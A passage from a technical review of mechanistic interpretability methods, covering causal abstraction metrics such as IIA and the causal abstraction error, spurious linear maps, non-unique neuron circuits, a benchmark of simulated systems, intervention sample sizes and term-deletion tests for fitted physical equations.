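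With non-linear maps, this algorithm had an IIA of 100% in untrained models of every size, none of which could do the task. The two smallest models still could not do it after training, and their IIA was lower than before. With linear maps, IIA came close to 100% only in the fully trained larger model, and it rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say this makes linear maps intuitively more credible, but acknowledge that they cannot justify this intuition formally. The IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

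Flexible maps did not always succeed. For an algorithm that copies the first vector, IIA stayed near 50% with every type of map, apparently because the non-linear maps were still not complex enough. In the language task, IIA was low when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another. Testing on unfamiliar inputs can therefore expose some maps that have only memorised answers, but not the map constructed in the proof, which is correct for every possible input.

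### Restricting the map to linear functions

The natural response is to allow only linear maps, for which the theorem does not hold. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent each variable along one or more directions in activation space.

There are reasons to assume that networks represent causal variables linearly. Neuroscientists also commonly use linear maps to relate brain activity to a model's variables, and Geiger and colleagues explain that information a linear function can extract is probably easy for later parts of the system to use. They mention small recurrent networks with clearly non-linear representations, but in August 2025 they knew of no non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. The assumption is therefore a reasonable bet for these models. But if a linear map fails to find an algorithm, the network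 may still be using that algorithm with a non-linear representation.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can also succeed for the wrong reason. When one direction in a layer distinguishes the inputs and an unrelated direction affects the output, the map can combine them into what looks like a single causal variable.

Two numbers are enough to illustrate this. Suppose g is −1 for sentences with a masculine subject and 1 for those with a feminine subject, and has no effect on the output. A second number, s, determines the verb, which is plural if s is positive. All the subjects are singular, so s is always −1. Now define a linear map with two coordinates:

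u = g and v = s − g

A masculine sentence has u = −1 and v = 0. If we copy u = 1 from a feminine sentence and convert back, we get g = 1 and s = v + u = 1, so the verb becomes plural. Copying u in the other direction leaves the verb singular. The swaps suggest that feminine subjects cause plural verbs, although g has no effect and s changes only because the map computes it from u as well as v.

The paper proves that a linear map of this kind exists whenever a layer separates the two groups of inputs clearly enough and some direction controls the output. A similar theorem with stricter conditions applies to rotations. The direction that separates the groups does not need to be related to the direction that controls the output.

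Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such maps in real models. In Pythia-1B, they trained a map that made the rule "masculine subject, singular verb; feminine subject, plural verb" appear to work under swaps. That rule contradicts the model's ordinary outputs, so it is easier to dismiss than their other example. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, and researchers had suggested that it might use a variable for carrying the one. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but adding a linear function of only two dimensions made it appear. A successful swap of the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 changes the answer from 91 to 81.

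Two further checks suggest that the model does not use the variable the researchers found. First, they moved the model's state to many different points in the two dimensions. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. If the variable were genuine, ordinary states should already lie in the region that produces their own outputs, as they did when the researchers tested normal subject-verb agreement. Second, the researchers removed both dimensions, and accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong but not conclusive evidence, because networks can compensate for missing parts. The model may still carry the one somewhere else.

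### Alternative groups of neurons in pretrained models

Many claims about large language models concern groups of neurons instead of complete algorithms. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". It argues that most individual neurons are understandable, contrary to the standard view that they mix unrelated concepts. One of its examples is a riddle about *The Lion King* that the model Qwen3-32B correctly answers with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons related to the film made the model answer "Simba" and left "Scar" with a probability of 24%. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left "Scar" at 91%.

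This shows that the group matters, but not that all 18 neurons are necessary or that no other group would have the same effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) investigated these questions in three smaller models, with groups selected for the purpose. Each group had 12 neurons, few enough to test all 4,096 subsets.

The questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", required two steps. In this example, the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of the 12 neurons from a run in which the model was asked only for the main character, and counted the answer as flipped if the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar". Copying all 12 neurons' activations flipped the answer in 28 of 32 cases across the three models, while copying those of 12 random neurons never did.

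Flipping the answer rarely required the full group of neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped it had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. This was much more common when the model's confidence was low, which Yavuz measured as the difference between its raw scores for the correct and intermediate answers. A difference of 4 makes the correct answer about 55 times as likely as the intermediate one.

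| Difference in scores before the intervention | Cases in which the full group flipped the answer | Cases with non-overlapping alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| 4 or more | 13 | 4 (31%) |

The percentages are only rough, because Yavuz chose the cut-off after looking at the results for one model and many of the same questions appear in the data for several models. Part of the pattern is expected, since a smaller initial difference takes fewer neurons to overcome, so 12 neurons can contain more separate groups that are large enough. In the nine confident cases without alternatives, other groups might still exist outside the 12 selected neurons. The alternatives are consistent with work by Chen and colleagues, cited by Yavuz, that found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models.

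In another of the paper's experiments, on a fourth model, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals made no difference. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on, and there is no evidence that they carry information about a particular city. Comparing them only with random neurons would have made them seem more specific than they are.

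The neurons for the two-step questions were more specific, since they had little effect on other questions. But copying in activations from an unrelated question still typically removed most of the model's preference for the correct answer, so some of the effect comes from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba".

### Too little evidence or too many causes

These studies show several different problems, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four that people often group together as fragility. The table gives illustrative examples.

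| Failure | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample or the settings | Two samples of inputs yield different circuits |
| Misspecification | Even the best permitted explanation fits poorly | Only linear maps are allowed, but the representation is non-linear |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Many mappings of the XOR network have perfect IIA |
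| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The study measures something other than what it claims | A classifier can read a concept from the activations, and the researcher concludes that the network uses it |

Comparisons with randomised networks help with many mismatches between what is measured and what is claimed, but the paper considers non-identifiability the deeper problem and distinguishes two sources of it. In underspecification, the evidence is insufficient to choose between explanations, as when several models predict the same data equally well. The usual remedy is to narrow the class of permitted explanations, for example by penalising complexity. In overdetermination, the system has several causal pathways, each sufficient alone for the behaviour. The remedy is to test the system further, usually with more targeted interventions.

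Preferring simpler explanations does not help with overdetermination, as a tiny network shows. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A circuit can keep A, B, both or neither, so there are four possible circuits. To test a circuit, we set the nodes outside it to 0.

| | Output for X = 0 and X = 1 | Output for X = 0 with A set to 1 | Output for X = 0 with B set to 1 |
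|---|---|---|---|
| **Full network** | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Circuit with A only** | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Circuit with B only** | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Circuit with A and B** | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Circuit with neither** | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits match the network's ordinary outputs: one with only node A, one with only node B, and one with both. If we prefer the smallest, the first two remain, and no general preference for simplicity can choose between them because the network treats A and B identically. Both are also wrong about what happens when we intervene on the node they leave out. Setting each node to 1 in turn rules them out, leaving only the circuit with both nodes.

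This works because we know which interventions to try. In a large network, the active pathways may depend on the input, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them. Still, adding questions cannot increase the number of explanations that answer all of them perfectly, so asking fewer does not help us find a unique one.

Yavuz's alternative groups may not be a case of overdetermination. In the network above, removing A alone leaves the ordinary outputs unchanged because B takes over, whereas Yavuz found that changing either of two separate groups was enough to flip the answer. There is therefore more than one way to disturb the computation, but the model may not have two independent ways of arriving at "Scar".

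### When several explanations are acceptable

One response is that we may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view, on which explanations only have to be useful for purposes such as prediction and control. Classical mechanics is a precedent, since its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* develops this view by treating an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the system for answering certain questions. Researchers have to declare the questions and their weights, the permitted types of explanation, and the measure of error. An IIA score fits this scheme, with swaps between inputs as the questions, all weighted equally. Once these choices are fixed, they objectively determine which explanations have the lowest error. If several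 tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them. For the ordinary outputs of the two-pathway network, the right answer would be that either pathway is sufficient.

This approach is weak because people may later use an explanation for something other than the declared questions. An engineer who wanted the two-pathway network to stop outputting 1 might rely on the A-only circuit, delete A, and find that the network still outputs 1. Researchers can also choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer, just as they can choose a convenient range of interventions. The paper acknowledges that its framework does not prevent this and asks only that researchers state their choice. Even with this pragmatic view available, the counts still matter to people who believe that a network has one true algorithm, because they need evidence that singles it out.

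The counts would be less troubling if many of the explanations were equivalent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, the two XOR formulas that differ only in their labels are equivalent if we allow relabelling. "Not P" and "Q and not P" are not equivalent, since a network could implement one without the other.

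Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva use an approximation that compares two networks without interpreting them first. They create variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should not affect the interpretation. They then check whether a network's internal representations are more similar to its own variant's or to the other network's. Two representations are similar if a linear function can convert one into the other. The score, called congruity, is 1 if a network's own variant is closer half of the time and 0 if it is always closer.

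They first tried this on networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms sorted the list and two counted, and each had 100 different implementations. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so it was hard to tell from their outputs which algorithm they used. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. When language models completed sentences about two people, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found the two families use different circuits.

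However, the method depends on knowing which components are irrelevant, and the counting studies call that into question. In the two-pathway network, an analyst who starts with the circuit containing only A can remove B and regard the result as another implementation of the same interpretation, while one who starts with the circuit containing only B can remove A. The two analysts would then be comparing different sets of networks, although both began with the same network.

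## Experiments on simulated systems whose true explanation is known

When many incompatible explanations pass a test, the test may be too weak. One way to find out is to try it on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular methods of analysing brain data to a classic microprocessor, which engineers understand at every level. The methods revealed some structure but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

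The July 2026 benchmark by Méloux and colleagues, which includes the spurious mediator from the first section, tests more than thirty metrics that score explanations. It pairs ten simulated systems with explanations widely accepted as correct, breaks the pairs in known ways, and checks which metrics can distinguish the intact pairs from the broken ones.

### Ten systems and 28 ways to break them

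| System | What the target system simulates | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Logic circuit | The wires of an adder for two-bit numbers | Integer addition with a carry |
| Transistor circuit | Voltages in a half-adder, which adds two bits | Logic gates |
| MOS 6502 processor | Transistors acting as switches | Logic gates, or the effect of each instruction on the registers (the chip's own small memory) |
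| Compiled transformer | A transformer whose weights a compiler generated from a program | The program, which ranks the numbers in a list by size |
| Gene network | Gene activity in six cells of a fly embryo | The Wg signal in one cell switches on Fz in its neighbours |
| Gas | 128 particles that attract and repel one another | The ideal gas law or the van der Waals equation |
| Predators and prey | Individual animals that reproduce, hunt and die | The Lotka-Volterra equations for population sizes |
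| Heat in one dimension | 1,000 particles moving at random in a box | The heat equation |
| Heat in two dimensions | Vibrations in a 16 × 16 lattice | The heat equation |
| Magnet | Spins of atoms, with a coupling that depends on distance | Spins on a rigid lattice (the Ising model) |

The paper describes 28 broken versions of these pairs. Sorted by what changes, they are:

| What changes | Broken versions | Example |
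|---|---|---|
| A rule in the explanation | 10 | The adder's explanation uses OR instead of XOR |
| A mechanism in the target system | 7 | One bit of a processor register is stuck at 0 |
| Noise in the target system | 8 | Random voltages disturb the adder's wires |
| The conditions | 2 | The gas is too dense for the ideal gas law |
| The map | 1 | The gene explanation is matched to cells that are not neighbours |

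Only one version changes the map, even though so many wrong explanations pass because the map is flexible. Counting noise as breaking the explanation is also debatable, because an adder with noisy wires still adds by carrying.

Most of the faults also change ordinary outputs, so detecting them doesn't require a causal test. A clear exception is a version of the adder's explanation that inverts the internal carry and then compensates in the next step, so the final sum is right even though the carry is wrong.

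The adder's explanation is also the only one that explicitly places a variable between the inputs and the outputs. The compiled transformer is the only neural network among the ten systems, but its variables are the numbers in the list and their ranks, so the benchmark does not test its internal activations. The processor's variables are registers and status flags, and the benchmark does not intervene on any transistors. The benchmark also holds the magnet's atoms still, which makes the coupling the same in both models. The ten systems therefore mainly test whether a metric gives sensible scores for very different kinds of model. Most of the evidence about causal structure comes from six smaller cases described below.

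### The causal abstraction error

Méloux and colleagues propose a metric of their own, the causal abstraction error (CAE), which turns the commuting condition from the first section into a number:

1. Draw a random intervention ν (nu) on the explanation by choosing how many variables to fix, which ones, and at what values.
2. Find a matching intervention μ (mu) on the target system, meaning one that the map τ translates into ν. If several match, pick one at random.
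3. Run both models and translate the system's output into the explanation's terms.
4. Measure the discrepancy D between the two outputs.
5. Repeat this many times and average the results.

In one line:

CAE = average of D( Run(E[ν]), τ(Run(M[μ])) ), where τ(μ) = ν

For the half-adder, suppose the draw is a = 1 and b = 0. Voltages between 4.5 and 5.5 volts count as 1 and those between −0.5 and 0.5 count as 0, so a matching intervention could set a to 4.8 volts and b to 0.2 volts. If the simulated sum is close to 5 volts and the carry close to 0, the two models agree and the discrepancy is 0. If the explanation wrongly uses OR to compute the sum, it errs only when a and b are both 1, where it predicts a sum of 1 and the circuit produces 0. A quarter of the draws that fix both inputs will reveal the mistake.

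This is the top-down version. The bottom-up version first draws an intervention on the system, then translates it into the explanation's terms. In theory, an explanation with zero error in one version also has zero error in the other, but imperfect explanations can score differently because the two versions sample cases at different rates. In the gene network, for example, the level of Wg can be 0, 1 or 2, and only 2 counts as active. A top-down draw makes the signal active half of the time, while a bottom-up draw that gives each level the same chance makes it active a third of the time.

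Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, defined measures similar to both versions for variables with finitely many values, but scored an explanation by its worst case, where CAE uses the average. They warn that picking uniformly among all matching states may make no physical sense. For example, one of the states matching a gas's temperature and volume has every particle in the same corner. The benchmark avoids this by starting the gas in a regular lattice and letting it settle.

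Zennaro and colleagues also point out that an explanation with a single variable has zero error, because it describes no effects of one variable on another. An explanation with a low CAE is likewise consistent with the system but not necessarily informative.

CAE adds a test of the parts of the system that are irrelevant according to the explanation. In some draws, it overwrites these parts with random values and leaves the explanation unchanged. If the output changes, the parts were relevant and the error increases. The test exempts parts that the analyst has declared internal, which may affect the output, as the second hidden layer of the XNOR network does.

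This exemption leaves almost nothing to perturb in the ten systems, because in most of them every part is either mapped or declared internal. One appendix lists the gene network and the adder as exceptions, but according to another, the adder has no left-out parts either. In the gene network, the left-out parts appear to be the Fz levels of two cells that are not neighbours of the signalling cell. The simulation runs for only one step, so these levels have little opportunity to affect anything. An analyst studying a real network could also avoid the test by declaring every inconvenient component internal.

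The gas simulation shows how CAE behaves as an explanation gradually worsens. The ideal gas law assumes that particles have no size and never interact, while the van der Waals equation corrects for their size and attraction. When the researchers used volume and temperature to predict pressure at low density, the error was 0.023 for the ideal gas law and 0.014 for van der Waals. As they increased the density, the ideal gas law's error rose steadily, while the van der Waals error stayed below 0.05 for longer. Both laws failed almost completely at densities above 0.45, nine times the starting value.

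Another test changed the explanation instead of the conditions. The ideal gas law makes pressure proportional to temperature. Replacing temperature with its square root raised the error to about 0.7, and replacing it with its 1.5 power gave an error of about 0.42. CAE is less reliable at ranking two good explanations. When the task was to predict volume from pressure, or temperature from pressure and volume, the ideal gas law had the lower error, even though van der Waals is the more refined theory. Each of these scores came from only ten samples.

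If CAE measures discrepancy by total variation distance (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) and the interventions at each level match up, the error across several levels of explanation is at most the sum of the errors between adjacent levels. For example, an error of 0.02 between transistors and gates and one of 0.03 between gates and instructions would guarantee an error of at most 0.05 between transistors and instructions.

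### Comparing more than thirty metrics

Méloux and colleagues compared CAE with metrics from four families:

- Observational metrics compare outputs on ordinary inputs. Mean squared error is one example, and others compare whole distributions or trajectories over time.
- Functional metrics compare how the outputs respond to changes of input, for instance how much of the output's variation each input accounts for.
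- Information-theoretic and representational metrics examine what information a system's internal states contain. Probes belong to this family.
- Causal metrics intervene on both models. This family includes IIA and CAE, as well as a check that states with the same label in the explanation lead to the same result.

After rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, the team required a metric to give intact pairs at most 0.10 and broken pairs at least 0.15. They chose these thresholds after looking at the scores. The causal abstraction metrics best separated intact from broken pairs and could score every system, unlike many of the others. Trajectory metrics need a system that changes over time, and two metrics that alter the explanation's own parameters gave no score on most systems. Several information-theoretic and functional metrics gave high errors to correct explanations.

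Some of these comparisons were unfair to the metrics that scored poorly. Sobol indices, a type of functional metric, had too few samples because all metrics shared one computing budget, and the paper warns against concluding that the indices are uninformative. Probes automatically score perfectly on systems whose map leaves the values unchanged. The ranking therefore partly reflects how well each metric suits this collection of systems.

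### Failures that ordinary outputs do not reveal

The six smaller cases better test whether a metric detects causal errors. Each compares a valid pair with an invalid one that gives the same outputs on ordinary inputs. One case is the spurious mediator, and of the other five, two change the target system and three change the explanation.

**Hidden confounder.** According to the explanation, the initial numbers of predators and prey determine the final numbers. The altered system also multiplies the final number of prey by

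1 + γr

where r is the amount of a resource that the explanation leaves out and γ (gamma) is the strength of its effect. In the valid system, γ is 0. The resource is normally 0, so the outputs match in both cases. But if γ is 0.5 and someone raises r to 0.2, the number of prey rises by 10%, while the explanation predicts no change. Strictly speaking, the resource is a hidden cause and not a confounder, because it affects only one of the variables.

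**XOR backup path.** All variables are binary. In the explanation, X causes M and M causes Y, and each effect copies its cause. Two further variables in the system, a and b, supposedly have no effect. In the valid system this is true, and y = m = x. In the invalid one,

y = m OR (a XOR b)

so y is 1 if m is 1 or if exactly one of a and b is 1. Both are 0 in ordinary operation, which leaves y = m.

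| x = m | a | b | y in the altered system | y in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | any | any | 1 | 1 |

Interventions on x or m do not expose the backup path, because a and b stay at 0. Setting both a and b to 1 does not expose it either, so a test has to perturb the left-out parts independently instead of switching them all on together.

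If a and b take random values and m is 0 half of the time, a quarter of these perturbations reveal the path. If CAE perturbs the left-out parts in half of its draws, one draw in eight reveals the path, and the chance that at least one of 30 draws does so is 1 − (7/8)^30, or about 98%.

**Wrong intermediate variable.** The system and the explanation both compute z = 2x + 3, but through different values of m:

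- System: m = 2x and z = m + 3
- Explanation: m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3

Setting m to 6 in both models gives z = 9 in the system and z = 7 in the explanation. An interchange intervention does not detect this error. If we copy m from a run with x = 3 into a run with x = 1, the system receives 6 and the explanation receives 9, and both give z = 9. The outputs match for every pair of inputs because each model receives a value in its own units.

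Whether this counts against IIA depends on the purpose of the explanation. If the map multiplied the system's m by 1.5, the explanation would be exactly right, so its causal arrows are correct and only its scale is wrong. This error is close to the harmless recoding discussed in the first section, but it matters to an engineer who uses the explanation to choose a value for m.

**Unreachable states.** An input of 0 or 1 determines M, which is always 0 or 2, although it could in principle also be 1 or 3. The system outputs 1 when M exceeds 1.5. The valid explanation outputs 1 when M is at least 2, and the invalid one when M is at least 1. They disagree only at M = 1, so fixing M at a value drawn uniformly from the four reveals the error in a quarter of draws. The strict and permissive definitions discussed earlier differ on whether an explanation has to be right about a state that never occurs,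 and the benchmark assumes that it does.

**Wrong causal direction.** This is the mirror image of the spurious mediator. In the system, x affects y only through m:

m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5

In the explanation, y = 3x + 2, so x affects y directly and m has no effect. At x = 1, the system and the explanation both give m = 3 and y = 5. If we set m to 7, the system gives y = 11 but the explanation still gives y = 5. The explanation has an arrow from x to y that should start at m, but no arrow points the wrong way, despite the name.

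Méloux and colleagues ran each comparison 100 times and counted a failure as detected if the scores of the valid and invalid pairs differed significantly.

| Failure | IIA | CAE without the test of left-out parts | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden confounder | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| XOR backup path | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Wrong intermediate variable | Missed | Detected | Detected |
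| Spurious mediator | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Unreachable states | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Wrong causal direction | Missed | Detected | Detected |

No observational, functional or information-theoretic metric separated the valid from the invalid pairs consistently.

IIA surprisingly missed the wrong causal direction, which a swap should expose as easily as the spurious mediator. For example, copying m = 7 from a run with x = 3 into a run with x = 1 gives 11 in the system but 5 in the explanation. IIA also detected the unreachable states, although swaps between ordinary runs should not expose them because they only copy 0 or 2. These results probably depend on how the benchmark implements IIA, including which variables it swaps and whether noise pushes M to unusual values, so they are weak evidence about swaps in general.

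The same team designed both CAE and the failures used to test it, which also qualifies its perfect record. The hidden confounder and the XOR path show up only in the parts an explanation leaves out, which CAE tests and the competing metrics do not. These cases show that such errors can exist and that common metrics cannot detect them, but not how often the errors occur in practice. The paper acknowledges that its choices are debatable and suggests that future versions include systems from other researchers and possibly blind evaluations.

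CAE is also limited because it takes the map as given. A wrong explanation can pass if someone makes the map complicated enough. It helps to give each variable of the explanation its own separate group of parts, to intervene on several variables at once, and to test left-out parts, but according to the paper, these measures do not eliminate the problem.

### How many interventions a test needs

For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell the valid explanation from the invalid one almost every time. The gas needed more because its measurements vary more from run to run. For the XOR path, no number of interventions was enough without the test of left-out parts. The gene network with added noise needed 25 to 30 interventions when they were drawn top-down and more when they were drawn bottom-up, because bottom-up draws often land close to a threshold, where noise can change the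 result even when the explanation is correct.

Testing the left-out parts also has a drawback. In the case of the unreachable states, perturbing extra variables sometimes pushed the valid system into unusual states as well, which raised its error and made the invalid explanation harder to distinguish from the valid one.

The figure of 30 comes from comparing many scores of an explanation known to be valid with many scores of one known to be invalid. Someone with a single explanation of an unfamiliar network has no explanation known to be valid to compare it with. An explanation that disagrees with the network on about 9.5% of random interventions still has a 5% chance of passing 30 tests. Ruling out an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 tests without a failure.

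Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, measured how much testing it takes to certify a single explanation. The method gives a confidence interval that stays valid even if researchers check it repeatedly and stop as soon as they like the result. The explanations were simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, each keeping only some of the 512 units in one layer. The tests swapped each remaining unit with 10% probability.

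| Units kept | Estimated agreement | Interventions to certify 90% agreement | Interventions to certify 95% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 99.0% | 64 | 252 |
| 128 | 91.7% | 4,725 | Not possible |

The number of interventions needed therefore depends on how far the explanation exceeds the required standard and on how severe the interventions are. When the probability of swapping each unit rose from 10% to 50%, the agreement of the 256-unit version fell from 99% to 69%, and none of the simplified networks reached 90%. The number of interventions is meaningful only if researchers also describe how they drew them. Asiaee adds that a precise score does not establish that an explanation has the right causal structure.

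Méloux and colleagues studied rare errors using the compiled transformer, which ranks the numbers in a list, starting from 0 for the smallest. The wrong explanation gives the first number the highest rank whenever it is the smallest. If the numbers are all different and in random order, the chance of this error is 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the list. They estimate that detecting the error 95% of the time takes about 2.5ℓ interventions, and results for lists of 2 to 15 numbers closely followed this linear trend.

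The estimate is slightly low for longer lists. At length 10, each list has a 10% chance of revealing the error, so the chance of drawing at least one revealing list in 25 tries is

1 − 0.9^25 ≈ 93%

Reaching 95% takes 29 tries. For rare errors in general, the number of tries is about 3 divided by the error rate, so an explanation that fails once in a million cases needs about three million random tests. According to the paper, this number does not depend on the network's depth or width, although each test of a larger network takes more computation. The interventions here were different lists, so the result applies to errors in the predicted output, not in an internal step.

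Averaging can hide rare errors even when the tests detect them. The wrong explanation fails on fewer than 7% of lists of length 15. If each discrepancy is at most 1, its average error is below 0.07, which is within the benchmark's expected range for a valid explanation. Scoring the worst case, as Zennaro and colleagues do, would reveal the problem, but random sampling may miss it.

Instead of drawing more random tests, one can search for failures deliberately, as the procedure from Khanzadeh and colleagues does. Asiaee sampled units with a strong influence on the next layer more often and corrected for the uneven sampling afterwards. This roughly doubled the number of interventions needed to certify the 256-unit network, from 64 to 131. Such targeted sampling is more useful for finding failures than for confirming that an explanation is good.

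### Planting hidden pathways in real language models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a common concern that results on synthetic benchmarks may not transfer to naturally trained transformers. Adding a known mechanism to a real model can reduce this problem. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four pretrained language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Like the XOR backup path, these pathways stay silent in ordinary operation.

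In the simplest version, each pathway consists of an added unit that computes

activation = max(0, s − b)

Here s measures how far the model's internal state points in a chosen direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest s on any prompt in the test set. The unit is therefore inactive on all of these prompts and doesn't change the model's answers. An intervention that pushes s above b activates the unit, which then influences the answer. Repeating the intervention with the planted units switched off shows whether the result depended on them.

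One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a map until its swaps produce the predicted answers. For three of the four pathway types, the planted units supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers in 81–100% of successful swaps. A researcher who saw only the successes would have concluded that DAS had found the model's own representation of gender.

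The two studies draw opposite conclusions from the same kind of structure. In the benchmark, a silent backup path invalidates the explanation, according to which a and b have no effect. For Liu and Chen, a silent path makes the intervention misleading, because they aim to explain what the model does on natural inputs. Both conclusions are reasonable, because an engineer who plans to modify the system needs to know about silent paths, while someone who only wants to know how the model normally chooses between "he" and "she" does not.

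It is difficult to tell from the intervention alone whether it activated a hidden pathway. On the gender task, two common measures of how far the altered state is from natural ones did worse than chance at picking out the successes that relied on planted units. Liu and Chen had more success with a method that restricts later units to the range they occupy in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. This worked well when the pathway made individual units unusually active, but was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

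Random perturbations of left-out parts can cause similar problems, because the rest of the network then receives signals it doesn't normally get. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, using ten small models with known circuits. They made altered circuits of the same size by swapping some of the known circuit's connections for others. For each pair of circuits, they checked whether the usual measure of faithfulness gave the better rating to the circuit that more often matched the full model's answers on new prompts.

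When zeros replaced the signals from outside the circuit, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in up to 77% of the comparisons with the known circuit, depending on the model. When activations from other prompts replaced them, the figure was at most 9%. Part of this difference is expected, because the researchers also used activations from other prompts to decide which circuit was better. But the choice of replacement can still determine which circuit scores higher. CAE's test of left-out parts uses random values, which may be no more natural to a trained network than zeros. A change in output may therefore mean that the left-out part has a role in the computation, or only that the random values disrupted the parts that do.

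## Changing the equations and wiring of scientific models

The systems in the previous section came with known explanations, but scientists usually start with measurements and must find the explanation themselves. If the explanation is an equation or a simulated circuit, they can test it by changing one part and running it again. Ronald Katende does this with equations fitted to physical data.

### Deleting a term from an equation

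A partial differential equation describes how a quantity changes over space and time. For example, the heat equation for a thin rod is

u_t = u_xx

where u is the temperature, u_t is how fast it changes, and u_xx is the curvature of the temperature profile. The equation makes peaks cool and dips warm up. To discover such an equation from data, researchers draw up a library of candidate terms, such as u, u² and u_xx, and a computer searches for a small set of terms that fits. They judge the fit by the residual, which is the amount left over when they insert the data into the equation and move every term to one side.

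Katende represents the solution with a physics-informed neural network, trained to both match the data and satisfy the equation. For the deletion test from the first section, Katende solves the equation again without a given term, or with a different coefficient, and compares the two trajectories.

The first version of this work, from June 2025, scores each term in two ways:

causal sensitivity index = ‖residual − residual without the term‖ / (‖residual‖ + δ)

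structural deviation = ‖solution without the term − original solution‖

The double bars stand for overall size across space and time, and δ is a constant that prevents division by zero. Only the structural deviation requires solving the equation again. In the numerator of the sensitivity index, everything cancels except the term itself, so a term can score highly just by being large. The denominator is also a problem, because a good fit makes the residual small and should push the scores of all sizeable terms far above 1. The published scores for real data are below 1, which is possible only if the residual plus δ is larger than each term.

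Both indices did badly in the benchmark by Méloux and colleagues, but the benchmark tested versions that measure changes in the agreement between two models instead of changes in a solution.

### Large terms with small effects

Katende's revised version focuses on the difference between improving the fit and affecting the solution. Its gap theorem shows that the effect of deleting a term depends on both the term's size and how the equation responds to it. The inverse of the linearised equation describes this response.

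A heated rod of length 1 illustrates this. Hold both ends at zero and add a heat source with k half-waves along the rod:

u_t = u_xx + sin(kπx)

The source has the same overall size for every whole number k, so it contributes the same amount to the residual whatever k is. But diffusion smooths out fine patterns much faster than coarse ones, so the source eventually adds only sin(kπx)/(kπ)² to the temperature. Deleting the source changes the peak temperature by about 0.1 if k = 1 and by about 0.001 if k = 10.

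The first version uses a mistaken example to make the same point. It adds the term ε sin(2πx) to the equation u_t = −π²u and claims that the solution stays the same because the new wave is orthogonal to the original one (their product averages to zero). But the old solution does not satisfy the new equation, because nothing in it balances the added term. The correct solution gains an extra wave that grows to a height of ε/π², or about a tenth of ε.

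### Terms that the data cannot separate

The revised version's aliasing theorem describes when an experiment cannot distinguish between candidate terms. In a table with one column per term and one row per measurement, some weighted sum of the columns may be zero in every row. Adding those weights to the terms' coefficients then does not change the fit. All such sets of weights make up the table's null space.

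Suppose the rod has no heat source and its temperature starts as sin(πx). Then u_xx equals −π²u at every point and time, so three equations fit perfectly:

- u_t = u_xx, in which heat only diffuses
- u_t = −π²u, in which heat only leaks out of the sides
- u_t = ½u_xx − ½π²u, in which it does both

A different starting profile would distinguish the two equations, but more measurements of the same experiment would not. If the rod starts at sin(2πx), it cools four times as fast as before under the first equation and at the same rate as before under the second.

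Deleting terms does not solve this problem. If heat in the real rod only diffuses but the computer has chosen the third equation, deleting the leakage term halves the rate of cooling. Leakage then counts as relevant in the test, although the rod does not leak, because the intervention changes only the explanation and so reveals what the fitted equation depends on. Finding out what affects the rod itself requires an experiment on the rod, such as heating it in a different pattern.

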